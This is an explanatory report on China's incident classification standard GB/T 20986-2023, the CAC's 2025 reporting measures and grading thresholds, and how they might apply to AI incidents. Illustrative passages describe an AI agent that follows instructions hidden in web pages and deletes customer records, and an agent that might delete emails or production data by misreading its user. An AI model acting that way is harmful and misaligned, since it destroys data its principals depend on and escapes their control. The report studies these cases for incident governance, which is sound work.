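# Extending Chinese cybersecurity incident classification standards to AI safety incidents

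## What are China's cybersecurity incident standards, and why apply them to AI?

GB/T 20986-2023, *Guidelines for category and classification of cybersecurity incidents*, is the Chinese national standard for sorting cybersecurity incidents by kind and ranking them by severity. It succeeds a 2007 guidance document with the same number, the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the category and classification of Information security incidents*. A company that finds an intruder in its network, or a hospital that loses patient records, can use the standard to name what happened and rank the damage on a four-level scale. In September 2025, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards published a guide that extends this scheme to generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators.

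AI systems can also cause trouble without an intrusion or a data leak. An AI agent may delete files that its user wanted to keep, or a fraudster may run scams with a chatbot that is working as designed. The scheme comes from cybersecurity, where typical incidents are network intrusions and data leaks, and how well it fits these AI incidents is an open question.

### Who writes and uses the standards

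The drafting committee is TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of the Standardization Administration of China, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). Under China's Standardization Law, representatives of interested parties on such committees draft and review the text of a standard, and a department under the State Council, China's cabinet, takes charge of issuing it. SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, published the law in English as *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017).

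The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet and AI regulator. Since August 2023, it has required providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Under the national emergency plan of February 2025, it also coordinates the response to cybersecurity, data security and information security emergencies (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025).

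Much of the technical work falls to CNCERT, the national computer network emergency response centre. The Cyber Policy Portal's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)* describes it as a non-governmental, non-profit centre, founded in 2001, that coordinates the country's incident responders and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. According to China Daily's *CNCERT network security incident disposal cooperation* (2022), it was handling over 100,000 incidents a year. CNCERT also worked with TC260, which drafts the standards, on the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures that they first published in September 2024.

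Some government offices use the incident standard. For instance, Beijing's bureau for government services and data lists it as an indispensable reference in *政务部门信息安全应急预案编制指南*, a draft guide to writing information security emergency plans for government departments.

### How binding each document is

Chinese national standards are either mandatory or recommended. Mandatory standards carry the prefix GB and cover matters such as health, the safety of life and property, and national security. Recommended standards carry the prefix GB/T, and the state encourages firms to use them. The incident standard is recommended, so a company that ignores it does not in itself break the law.

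A recommended standard can still become binding in two ways. If a company publicly declares that it follows one, its products and services must meet it, and the company is liable in civil law if they don't. More importantly here, a law or regulation can refer to a standard, and obeying the law then requires following the standard.

*The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws* (Xi and Liu, 2026) found that laws rarely make recommended standards compulsory by referring to them. A keyword search of the national standards platform returned 568 national standards on network or information security, of which five are mandatory, including one on labelling AI-generated content. The Cybersecurity Law refers to standards in three articles, each time only to the "mandatory requirements" of national standards, and Xi and Liu conclude that this excludes every recommended (GB/T) standard. Ministries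 have gone further in their own rules, where a reference to a recommended standard can make it compulsory. A 2007 regulation on the protection of information systems names sixteen standards directly, including recommended ones.

A practice guide, which the TC260 secretariat issues itself, has less standing than a recommended standard. In the preface to its guide on data security risk assessment (*网络安全标准实践指南*, 2023), the secretariat describes the series as technical documents that spread knowledge of the standards and give practical guidance. When it announced that guide, the secretariat said that good experience with it could inform a later national standard. The generative AI guide of September 2025 belongs to the same series and is not binding.

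It may become more formal, though. TC260 published a technical document on basic requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a recommended national standard on the same subject followed in April 2025. CSET (2025), a survey of translated standards from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the document as a source for the standard.

The CAC's Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents ("the reporting measures") are binding regulation. They took effect on 1 November 2025 and require network operators to report incidents. The CAC's December 2023 draft had already proposed punishing operators that failed to report, according to Global Times' *China releases document for soliciting opinions on management of cybersecurity incident reporting* (2023).

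All of these texts can be revised. The Standardization Law calls for a review of each standard, generally within five years, so the incident standard should be due for review by about 2028. Outsiders may find the changes hard to follow because the law only encourages free publication of recommended standards, and CSET noted that the full texts of new generative AI safety standards often appeared months late.

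### What kind of incident, and how bad

Users of the incident standard assign each incident a category (分类) and a grade (分级). The category is one of ten kinds of incident, such as a network attack or a data security incident. The grade is the incident's severity: Level 1 is particularly major, Level 2 major, Level 3 relatively major and Level 4 general. Neither determines the other. A leak of customer records is a data security incident whether it affects a corner shop or a national bank, but the two leaks would hardly deserve the same grade.

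The national emergency plan illustrates this distinction. It applies the same four level names to floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. The kind of event determines which agency leads. The National Health Commission handles medical emergencies, the Ministry of Emergency Management handles natural disasters and workplace accidents, and the CAC handles cyber events. The grade determines which level of government takes command. This is normally the province for a particularly major or major event, the city for a relatively major one, and the county for a general one. Reporting also depends on the grade, except that officials must immediately report anything that could become a major or particularly major event, whatever its current grade.

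If officials rate an event too low, a county government may end up in charge of an event that needed the provincial government, and reports may reach higher authorities too slowly.

The plan also has four warning levels (red, orange, yellow and blue), which are separate from its incident grades. A warning concerns an event that is about to happen or has become more likely. Officials set its level by the urgency of the threat, how it is developing and the harm it might do. For example, they can issue a red flood warning before any water has risen, and they grade the flood itself separately if it happens.

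### One word for safety and security

A cybersecurity committee deals with AI safety partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm), as a translator's note to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) explains. The word covers the work of both an engineer who keeps a bridge from falling down and a guard who keeps someone from blowing it up.

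Translators differ on whether to use "safety" or "security" in the title of the April 2025 national standard on generative AI services. CSET translates it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, while Zhang and colleagues call it "Basic Security Requirements". Either way, the full title begins with "Cybersecurity Technology", which places the safety of AI models within cybersecurity.

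*Anquan* has a broader meaning than either "safety" or "security". In the draft standard on training data that CSET translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, it covers people's physical safety, protection against disinformation, and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule. An "AI security incident" in a Chinese document could therefore be a hacked server or a chatbot that criticised the Party, so it may not be an AI safety incident in the sense usual elsewhere.

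Language is only part of the explanation, because the CAC already regulated generative AI and a cybersecurity committee was a natural place to work out the technical detail. TC260 is also not the only committee working on AI standards. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that follows Chinese AI policy, reports that the industry ministry set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance.

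### Why the question arose in 2025

TC260 released the first draft of its generative AI guide in December 2024. Three months earlier, an international group of experts that included the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao had urged governments to build institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". The technical work therefore began before the 2025 political statements that analysts usually cite as its background, though those statements gave it much more weight.

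The first was the national emergency plan, which replaced a version from 2005. It mentions AI security once, in a long list of things authorities should monitor, alongside infectious diseases, food and drug safety and unusual financial movements. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, though one item in a list is weak evidence for that. The plan also sets out the types of emergency it covers, which include cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents but not AI incidents. Authorities would therefore have to classify an emergency caused by AI as another type, most plausibly one of those three. This is perhaps the most practical reason to ask whether the cybersecurity scheme can grade such an emergency.

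The second statement came from Xi Jinping, who told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on 25 April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks. He called for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The official English wording in China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) is nearly the same. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found this much more specific than the general references to AI supervision in earlier policy statements.

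This has created few new duties so far. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* interprets it as adding no legal requirements. The most concrete result is the generative AI guide. TC260 adopted it on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025), and published it a week later with the ten categories of the incident standard. Concordia AI noted that the guide covers frontier risks, meaning the dangers of the most capable models, only briefly.

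In August 2026, China's industry ministry, together with Chinese companies and a Korean university, submitted the *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecoms standards.

### Three kinds of AI event

A *behavioural failure* occurs when an AI system does something harmful or unauthorised that neither its operator nor an attacker intended. CNCERT warned of such a failure in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks for users, was spreading through Chinese companies and local governments. It said the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data. If an attacker had planted the instruction to delete, the same loss would result from an attack, which is a familiar kind of cybersecurity incident.

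In *misuse*, a person uses a working system to cause harm. For example, OpenAI has caught people using its models for automated scams, influence operations and malware.

The third kind is the discovery of a *dangerous capability*, something a model can do that could enable severe harm. Such a discovery matters even if nobody has used the model in an attack. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on tests of fifteen code-writing models and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model.

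Whether an event counts as an incident depends on how far it has progressed. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer database, and the agent follows instructions hidden in web pages.

- The flaw that lets a web page steer the agent is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that someone could exploit.
- The agent's access to the database while the flaw remains is an *AI hazard*: a condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so.
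- If the agent starts to delete records and an engineer cuts it off before it erases any, the company has had a *near miss*.
- If the records are gone, it has had an *incident*.

Chinese practice already makes some of these distinctions. In its 2023 guide on data security, TC260 separated incidents from "hidden dangers", the threats, weaknesses and other problems that may lead to an incident. Vulnerabilities have their own reporting channel. Xi and Liu explain that rules from 2021 require suppliers of network products to report them to the industry ministry within two days.

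The line between a hazard and an incident is less clear. The emergency plan defines emergencies as sudden events that "cause or may cause" serious social harm, in Chinascope's English translation. An event can therefore call for an emergency response before it has hurt anyone, as long as something has happened. A near miss could qualify if the harm it threatened was serious enough. A worrying test result is harder to classify as a sudden event, because the model may have had the ability for months before anyone tested for it.

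## How does GB/T 20986-2023 classify and grade an incident?

To apply the incident standard, an organisation first checks that an event meets the definition of a cybersecurity incident and then assigns a category and a grade. The grade depends on how important the affected object is, how much business the organisation lost and how much harm society suffered.

The standard took effect on 1 December 2023. The foreword to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2023) lists the organisations that drafted it, none of which was mainly an AI developer. They include security companies, CNCERT, research institutes of China's two big power grid operators and the phone maker OPPO.

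### What counts as an incident

Clause 3.4 of the standard, which the Beijing draft guide on government emergency plans reproduces, sets three conditions for a cybersecurity incident:

- It has a cause such as human action, a network attack, a vulnerability, a defect or fault in software or hardware, or force majeure (something beyond anyone's control, such as an earthquake).
- It harms a network or information system, or the data or business applications inside it.
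- It has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy.

The condition about causes excludes almost nothing, because "human action" covers mistakes as well as malice and the Chinese list of causes ends with 等 ("and so on"). CBL Translations' English version of the reporting measures, which contains nearly the same definition, also lists the causes only as examples.

The harm requirement is a stricter test, although it covers harm to a broad range of things. The 2007 version defined an information system as computers with their equipment and networks, working together with people. The 2023 standard defines it as any combination of applications, services, IT assets or other components that handle information, so an online service qualifies even if no particular machine is identified. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or not.

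The 2007 document covered events that harmed an information system *or* had a negative effect on society. The 2023 definition drops the "or", and the natural reading of the Chinese is that an incident must meet both conditions. *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025), a summary of the reporting measures by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also joins them with "and".

On that reading, a false rumour on a social network that is running normally would not be an incident, because nothing has happened to the network, its data or its applications. But the standard has a category for harmful content, with false information as a sub-category, so the drafters evidently meant such cases to count. Users therefore have to interpret harm to a "business application" broadly, or accept that the categories are wider than the definition. The same problem arises when a chatbot produces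 harmful text while its software is running normally.

Chinese officials set a low bar for an incident's effect on the state, society or the economy. For example, Level 4 in the Beijing draft guide could include a data leak at a corner shop, because it covers incidents that do some damage to particular citizens or organisations, even if they have basically no effect on national security, social order, the economy or the public interest.

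Chinese standards also contain a looser term, "information security incident", which requires only *possible* harm to an organisation's assets or operations, whereas a cybersecurity incident must have caused harm. The Beijing draft guide uses both terms and takes its definition of the looser one from the national glossary of security terms. The two are easy to confuse in translation.

### The ten categories

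The Beijing draft guide lists all ten categories with their sub-categories, and the names match those in the standard's foreword. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Category | Sub-categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs (恶意程序) | 10 | A virus spreads through an office and corrupts its files. |
| Network attacks (网络攻击) | 21 | Attackers flood a shop's website with traffic until it goes down. |
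| Data security (数据安全) | 12 | A thief copies a company's customer database. |
| Information content (信息内容安全) | 8 | Fraudsters post fake investment offers on a forum. |
| Equipment failure (设备设施故障) | 5 | A data centre loses power and its servers stop. |
| Improper operation (违规操作) | 9 | An administrator types the wrong command and shuts down a payment system. |
| Hidden dangers (安全隐患) | 3 | A security team finds an unpatched flaw in a mail server. |
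| Abnormal behaviour (异常行为) | 3 | A server sends unusual amounts of traffic at night and nobody knows why. |
| Force majeure (不可抗力) | 5 | A flood destroys a server room. |
| Other (其他) | none | A harmful event matches none of the other nine categories. |

Each of the first nine categories has its own "other" sub-category as well, so few incidents should need the tenth.

Some of these labels are broader or narrower than they sound. Improper operation includes abuse of access rights and copyright violations as well as accidental errors. Abnormal behaviour has only two named sub-categories, unusual access and unusual traffic, so it covers symptoms on a network. It probably works best as a temporary label, because investigators who learn that unusual night-time traffic came from a thief copying files can reclassify the incident as data theft. The hidden dangers category is awkward to grade because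 an unexploited flaw has not yet harmed anything.

The 2023 revision expanded the 2007 document's seven categories and 28 sub-categories to ten categories and 76 sub-categories. The network attack category grew most, from seven sub-categories to 21, with additions such as supply chain attacks, in which an intruder reaches a target through one of its suppliers. The revision also added ransomware and cryptocurrency-mining viruses to the malicious program category. The "information destruction" category became "data security" and gained six sub-categories, including privacy violation and data poisoning (planting false or harmful data in a dataset). Data poisoning is a well-known way to attack machine learning, so the standard already covers at least one kind of attack on AI.

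GB/T 20986-2023 adds three new categories: improper operation, hidden dangers and abnormal behaviour. Before the revision, an accident caused by a careless employee usually fell under equipment failure or information loss.

The content category also changed. In 2007 it covered illegal content, calls for rallies, and online discussion of social affairs that had grown into a "sensitive" hot topic. The 2023 sub-categories are types of material: reactionary propaganda, the promotion of terrorism, pornography, false information, infringement of rights, spam and online fraud. A political post and a scam can therefore fall into the same category.

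### When an incident fits two categories

The categories overlap because they rest on different principles. The 2007 document based its categories on a combination of an incident's cause, form and result, and the Beijing draft guide describes the current categories in much the same way. For example, a virus that deletes a database fits both "malicious programs", which describes a cause, and "data security", which describes what was harmed.

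The 2007 document deals with some overlaps within a category. For example, it defines a worm as a self-spreading program *other than* a virus, and it has a sub-category for blended attacks that combine several kinds of malicious program. But it has no rule for choosing between categories, and neither the foreword of the 2023 standard nor the Beijing draft guide mentions one.

In the 2007 version, website defacement was the standard example of altered information, which belonged to the information destruction category. The 2023 revision made it a sub-category of network attacks. A defacement that displays a political slogan also resembles reactionary propaganda, which belongs to the information content category. The Beijing draft guide classifies such an incident as a network attack and takes the slogan into account when grading it.

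The same guide lets departments merge or subdivide categories to suit their work. The guide itself merges some. It lists defacement, the hijacking of a website's domain name and the planting of hidden links as separate sub-categories, but its sample plan for defacement treats the other two as forms of defacement. If two departments merged or subdivided categories differently, their incident statistics would not be comparable.

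The China Optimization Society of Capital Construction's 2024 standard for tools that monitor critical infrastructure departs further from the list. It adopts the four grades as codes 1 to 4 but has its own short list of incident types, including attacks, weak passwords and malformed data packets.

Since category and grade are separate, choosing one category over another should not by itself change the grade. An informative annex to the 2023 standard relates categories to levels, but only as guidance. A second annex, which is a formal part of the standard, gives each kind of incident a code for use in reports. An organisation can report the code that best describes the main damage and mention the rest in the text.

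### How three factors become one grade

The 2007 document contains a complete rule for combining the factors. The 2023 revision kept the basic design but renamed the factors and reworded the levels, so the 2007 rule illustrates the scheme's logic but not its current wording.

GB/T 20986-2023 rates the affected object as particularly important, important or ordinary. The 2007 version also had three ratings, but the object was always an information system. Users judged how much the system's work mattered to national security, the economy and social life, and how heavily that work depended on the system. The 2023 standard cites the national guide to classified protection, a scheme under which Chinese operators assign their networks a protection level according to the damage a failure would do. Many operators therefore already have a rough measure of importance.

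Loss and social effect each had four steps in 2007:

| Step | Loss to the organisation | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of the system is paralysed or key data is badly compromised, and the organisation cannot bear the cost of recovery. | Most of one or more provinces is affected, with social unrest or a grave threat to national security. |
| 2 | There is a long outage or partial paralysis, at a huge but bearable cost. | Most of one or more cities is affected, with public panic or a threat to national security. |
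| 3 | An interruption clearly reduces efficiency, at a considerable cost that the organisation can easily bear. | Parts of one or more cities are affected, with some disturbance of social order. |
| 4 | There is a brief interruption at a small cost. | Part of one city is affected, and only particular people or organisations suffer. |

Importance and loss together give one grade:

| Affected system | Loss step 1 | Loss step 2 | Loss step 3 | Loss step 4 |
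|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly important | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Important | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Ordinary | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

The effect on society gives a second grade, with step 1 corresponding to Level 1, step 2 to Level 2, and so on. The incident receives the more severe of the two grades.

A short formula reproduces the whole rule. Let *i* be the importance of the system (1 for particularly important, 2 for important, 3 for ordinary), *l* the loss step and *s* the social step. Then

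grade = min(*s*, *i* + *l* − 1, 4)

where a lower number means a more severe incident. Each step down in importance makes the grade from loss one level milder, until it reaches Level 4. The importance of the system has no influence on the grade from social effect.

An incident on an ordinary system therefore cannot be graded above Level 3 because of the owner's losses, even if the owner goes bankrupt. Only its effect on society can raise it to Level 2 or Level 1. This matters for small services whose failures mainly hurt people other than the owner.

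The loss scale is relative to the organisation. A recovery bill of ten million yuan might ruin a private clinic but have little effect on a national bank, so the clinic's loss could be two or three steps more severe. The importance factor has the opposite effect, because the bank's systems will usually rank higher.

Neither scale counts deaths or injuries. A person's death can affect the grade only as damage to the public interest or to an individual, and damage to individuals alone falls in the lowest level of the social scale. The social scale also measures an incident's reach by the territory affected, which works for a regional power cut but is harder to apply to an online service that harms a few people in each of thirty provinces.

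The 2023 revision changed what each factor covers. "Information system" became "affected object", and "system loss" became "business loss", which shifts the focus from damage to the system to disruption of the organisation's work. "Social impact" became "social harm". The 2007 text referred to a system's key data, but the new one refers to important data and sensitive personal information, so a leak of medical records can count as a severe loss even if the hospital's computers keep working. The revision also added a description of the grading process.

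### Where users have to judge

The 2007 scales contain no numbers, so careful people could disagree about whether an outage was "long" or a cost "huge". Authorities that use the standard often add their own figures. For example, the Beijing draft guide puts an outage in Level 4 if it lasts up to 30 minutes on a system at the third protection level, or up to two hours on a system at the second.

The guide also considers timing, which is not one of the three factors. Defacement with a political slogan is Level 4 outside a "sensitive period". The guide doesn't define this term, but in Chinese official usage it usually refers to major political meetings and anniversaries. The same defacement would presumably be graded as more severe during a sensitive period.

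Departments may adjust the levels as well as the categories. The sample plan in the guide adds a fifth, "self-managed" level for minor outages and data problems that fall below Level 4. In the 2007 scheme, Level 4 covered every incident that did not meet the conditions for a more severe level.

An incident's first grade is also a provisional estimate, because grading happens while facts are still coming in. Under the sample plan, staff who can't yet tell how severe an incident is must report it to the department's leadership at once, and the department must step up its response if the incident gets out of control.

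The standard can still help by giving people a shared vocabulary. Engineers at TravelSky, which runs booking and check-in systems for Chinese airlines, applied it to their passenger service system from design through to emergency drills. 杨, 李 and colleagues (2024) report in *GB/T 20986-2023在PSS民航旅客服务系统业务场景下的应用实践* that this gave different parts of the company a common understanding of what an incident is and made emergency handling more efficient. They describe their own company's project, so this is weak evidence that independent users would agree on a grade.

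### A ransomware attack on a hospital

Ransomware is malware that encrypts files so attackers can demand money for the key. According to *医院网络安全托管服务（MSS）实施指南* (2025), a guide from the Chinese Hospital Association's information committee (CHIMA), ransomware attacks are frequent and can interrupt patient care.

Suppose an employee at a large city hospital opens a phishing email, and ransomware spreads through the network. For three days, doctors can't open patient records and outpatients can't register. The attackers have also copied some of the records. Technicians then restore the systems from backups, at a cost that is huge but that the hospital can bear.

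The event meets the definition because an attack caused it, it harmed data and business applications, and patients across part of the city went without care.

The incident fits best under malicious programs, in the ransomware sub-category. The phishing email was also a network attack, and copying the records was data theft, which belongs to data security. Ransomware is the better label because it did most of the damage. The report should still mention the theft, since restoring the hospital's files from backups won't make the stolen records private again.

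To grade the incident, the hospital first needs to rate the importance of its system. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules on cybersecurity in medical institutions give priority to critical infrastructure and to networks at the third protection level or above. If the hospital's network is at the third level, "important" is a reasonable rating. A long outage at a huge but bearable cost is loss step 2. Under the 2007 rule, an important system with a step 2 loss gives Level 3. The disturbance in part of one city is social step 3, which also gives Level 3, so the incident is graded "relatively major".

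Small changes in the facts or the judgements alter this result:

- If the ransomware had also destroyed the backups and the hospital could not afford to recover, the loss would be step 1 and the incident Level 2.
- If officials then rated the system as particularly important, it would be Level 1. They would have an argument for this, since CHIMA describes hospitals as an important part of the country's critical information infrastructure.
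- If a patient died because an operation came too late, the grade might stay at Level 3, because the scales do not count deaths.

The attack could also receive a different grade when the hospital reports it. The CAC issued its own grading guide with the reporting measures and based it on the 2023 standard. The guide uses the same three factors, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*. As in the 2007 rule, an incident needs to meet only one condition for a more severe level to be graded at that level, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. But in Latham & Watkins' translation, a serious loss to an "important" system, with a long interruption or partial paralysis, is a major incident. The attack, which is Level 3 under the 2007 rule, would then be Level 2.

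## Which incidents must be reported, and what thresholds decide the grade?

A grade under the incident standard has no legal consequences by itself, but the CAC's reporting measures require network operators to report incidents of Level 3 severity or worse within hours. Most lawyers who have written about the measures think operators don't have to report Level 4 incidents. A grading guide annexed to the measures sets numerical thresholds for the levels.

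China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law already required companies to report incidents, but they lacked a common procedure, common criteria and a central place to send reports, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025). The incident reporting measures supply these. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) therefore treats them as adding detail to existing duties.

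### Who has to report

The measures apply to network operators that build or run networks in China or provide services through them. In CBL Translations' English text, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the term covers the owner or manager of a network and any provider of network services. The Cybersecurity Law defines "network" just as broadly, as any system of computers or other terminals that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information according to set rules. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, concludes that companies in any industry are likely to count as network operators.

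A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public easily fits this definition, because it runs servers that process users' messages and provides a service over the internet. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download is harder to classify. The developer has its own network, but if the model fails on a customer's server, the customer operates the affected network and would presumably have to report the incident.

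Operators must require their security and maintenance suppliers, by contract, to tell them promptly about incidents. The supplier also helps with the report, but the operator remains responsible for it, according to CMS. A bank that pays another firm to run its AI assistant would therefore have to report an incident that the other firm understands better.

### Why Level 4 is exempt

An operator that learns of an incident first grades it using the guide annexed to the measures. Article 4 then requires a report if the incident is Level 3, 2 or 1. English translations name the levels differently, which can mislead readers. CBL Translations and Bird & Bird use "major" for Level 3, while most others use it for Level 2.

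Zhong Lun links the tiers to the broad definition of an incident. Without a cut-off, a corner shop could have to report a data leak to the provincial regulator.

Article 4 lists only the three higher levels, which suggests that operators need not report Level 4 (general) incidents. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), which a Beijing law firm wrote for Japan's trade promotion agency, reads it this way, as do CMS, Morgan Lewis and Zhong Lun. Latham & Watkins argues instead that the deadlines do not depend on severity, so an operator would technically have to report even a general incident within four hours.

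A company with a Level 4 incident may still have to give notice under another law. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to notify the authorities and the people affected when personal information has leaked or may have leaked, however few people are involved. A chatbot provider that exposed 5,000 users' conversations could have to give that notice even if the measures didn't require it to report the incident.

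Another set of rules, in force since January 2025, covers risks that have not yet caused harm. According to Latham & Watkins, companies must report a flaw in a network product or service within 24 hours if the flaw threatens national security or the public interest.

### Who receives the report, and how fast

The deadline depends on the type of operator. It is shortest for operators of critical information infrastructure, whom the authorities have notified of that status.

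| Operator | First report goes to | Deadline | Next step for Levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The department that oversees infrastructure protection in its industry, and the police | 1 hour | The department informs the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central government bodies and units directly under them | Their own cyberspace affairs office | 2 hours | The office informs the national CAC within 1 hour |
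| All other operators | The provincial CAC | 4 hours | The provincial CAC informs the national CAC within 1 hour |

Most AI companies would belong in the last row. According to Bird & Bird, the four hours start when the operator discovers or becomes aware of the incident, so they include the time it spends working out the grade. That may be enough for a server outage, but it is very little time to find out why an AI agent deleted a customer's files or how many other customers have the same problem.

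Operators must also follow any reporting rules for their own industry, such as those for securities firms and medical institutions, and promptly report suspected crimes to the police. Separate rules cover incidents involving state secrets.

Members of the public can also report incidents. The CAC set up a hotline (12387), a website, an email address, a fax number and two WeChat channels. CNCERT's name and web domain appear on several of these.

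### What the report contains

The first report has to identify the organisation and the affected system. It also has to give the time, place, type and grade of the incident, the harm so far, and what the operator has done about it. For ransomware, the operator adds the sum demanded, the payment method and the date. The remaining items are:

- how the incident may develop and what further harm it may do;
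- a preliminary analysis of the cause;
- leads for investigators, such as possible attackers, their route in and the vulnerabilities they used;
- planned measures and requests for help;
- steps to preserve the scene;
- anything else that the authorities should know.

An operator that cannot yet establish an incident's cause or likely development may report the basic facts first and the rest later. Sources differ on the deadline for the rest. CBL Translations gives 24 hours and JETRO gives 72, while the other law firms write only "promptly" or "in a timely manner". JETRO's figure also appears in the notes to its copy of the report form, so it may come from the form rather than the measures themselves.

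The operator must send a final report within 30 days of resolving the incident. The report must cover the incident's causes, the response, the damage, who was responsible, and what the operator has corrected and learned.

JETRO's version of the reporting form, which follows the one in the CAC's WeChat reporting channel, has nine boxes for the type of incident. They match the incident standard's ten categories, except that information content, which includes false information and online fraud, has no box. An operator whose chatbot had spread false information would probably have to tick "other". Operators are also asked to cite the clause of the grading guide that justifies the grade.

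### The numerical thresholds

For each level, the guide begins with three general descriptions, covering damage to important systems, loss or theft of data, and any other threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. It then lists conditions that "generally" put an incident at that level. This table gives the figures from Morgan Lewis' translation, with one correction. Each figure is a minimum, and an incident needs to meet only one condition to qualify for a level.

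| What the guide counts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time that a key government or news website is unreachable | 24 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Time that critical infrastructure is entirely down | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Time that its main functions are down | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| People whose daily life the incident disrupts | 50% of a province, or 10 million | 50% of a city, or 1 million | 30% of a city, or 100,000 |
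| People whose personal information leaks | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Time that unlawful content stays on a hacked site's homepage | 6 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Time that it stays on another page | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Reposts of the content on social platforms | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
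| Views or clicks | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The corrected figure is the Level 2 threshold for the number of people. Morgan Lewis gives 10 million, the same as for Level 1. Latham & Watkins gives 1 million, which fits the pattern across levels and matches the earlier draft.

Level 4 has no figures. It covers any other incident that poses "a certain threat" or has a certain impact.

The word "generally" means that the figures indicate the usual grade but allow exceptions. A leak affecting 900,000 people is below the Level 3 figure, but it could still be Level 3 if the data were sensitive enough to threaten social stability.

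The hospital ransomware attack is Level 2 under the guide's general descriptions, but the figures could raise it to Level 1. If the hospital is critical information infrastructure and the attack stopped its main functions for three days, the outage lasted three times as long as Level 1 requires. The hospital would then have one hour to report instead of four.

Unlike the 2007 loss scale, the CAC's loss figures are absolute, so a loss of ten million yuan points to Level 3 for an organisation of any size.

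The guide has no rule for adding up harm across organisations, which could matter a great deal for AI. If a faulty model update causes 200 companies to lose 100,000 yuan each, the total of 20 million yuan reaches Level 2 when counted as one incident, but if each loss is counted separately, each is far below Level 3 and nobody has to report anything.

### What changed from the draft

The best-known figures in the CAC's December 2023 draft survived. Level 1 still begins at 100 million people's data, 100 million yuan of direct loss or a million views of unlawful content. A comparison with the Chinese text of the draft guide shows that other thresholds moved, some of them a long way:

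| Threshold | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure entirely down, Level 2 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Critical infrastructure entirely down, Level 3 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Its main functions down, Level 2 | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Its main functions down, Level 3 | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Share of a province's population affected, Level 1 | 30% | 50% |
| Share of a city's population affected, Level 2 | 30% | 50% |
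| Share of a city's population affected, Level 3 | 10% | 30% |

The CAC thus became stricter about infrastructure outages and more lenient about the share of people affected. Some summaries still give old figures. JETRO's, for example, uses the draft's outage times for Level 3.

The CAC also relaxed the rule on unlawful content. The draft did not sort online platforms by size, but under this rule in the final guide, an incident can be Level 1 only if the platform is "super large" and Level 2 only if it is at least large.

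Another change could bring more AI incidents into scope. The draft applied its absolute thresholds, such as 100,000 people at Level 3, only to water, electricity, gas, oil, heating and transport. The final version adds medical care, shopping and a catch-all for other aspects of work and daily life. If an AI service failed and 100,000 people could not do their jobs, its provider would now have to consider whether that was a Level 3 incident.

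Ordinary companies also have more time to report than the draft allowed. Cao (2023), in *Regulation aims for safer cybersecurity*, reported that the draft gave operators one hour to report an extremely serious case. That limit now applies only to critical infrastructure.

### What the thresholds leave out

Like the 2007 scales, the guide has no thresholds for deaths or injuries, though it does count people whose medical care is disrupted. It does not mention psychological harm. If a medical chatbot gave three patients fatal advice, none of the guide's numerical thresholds would apply. The incident could reach Level 3 only under the general clause on serious effects on the public interest, and the guide does not specify how many deaths that would take.

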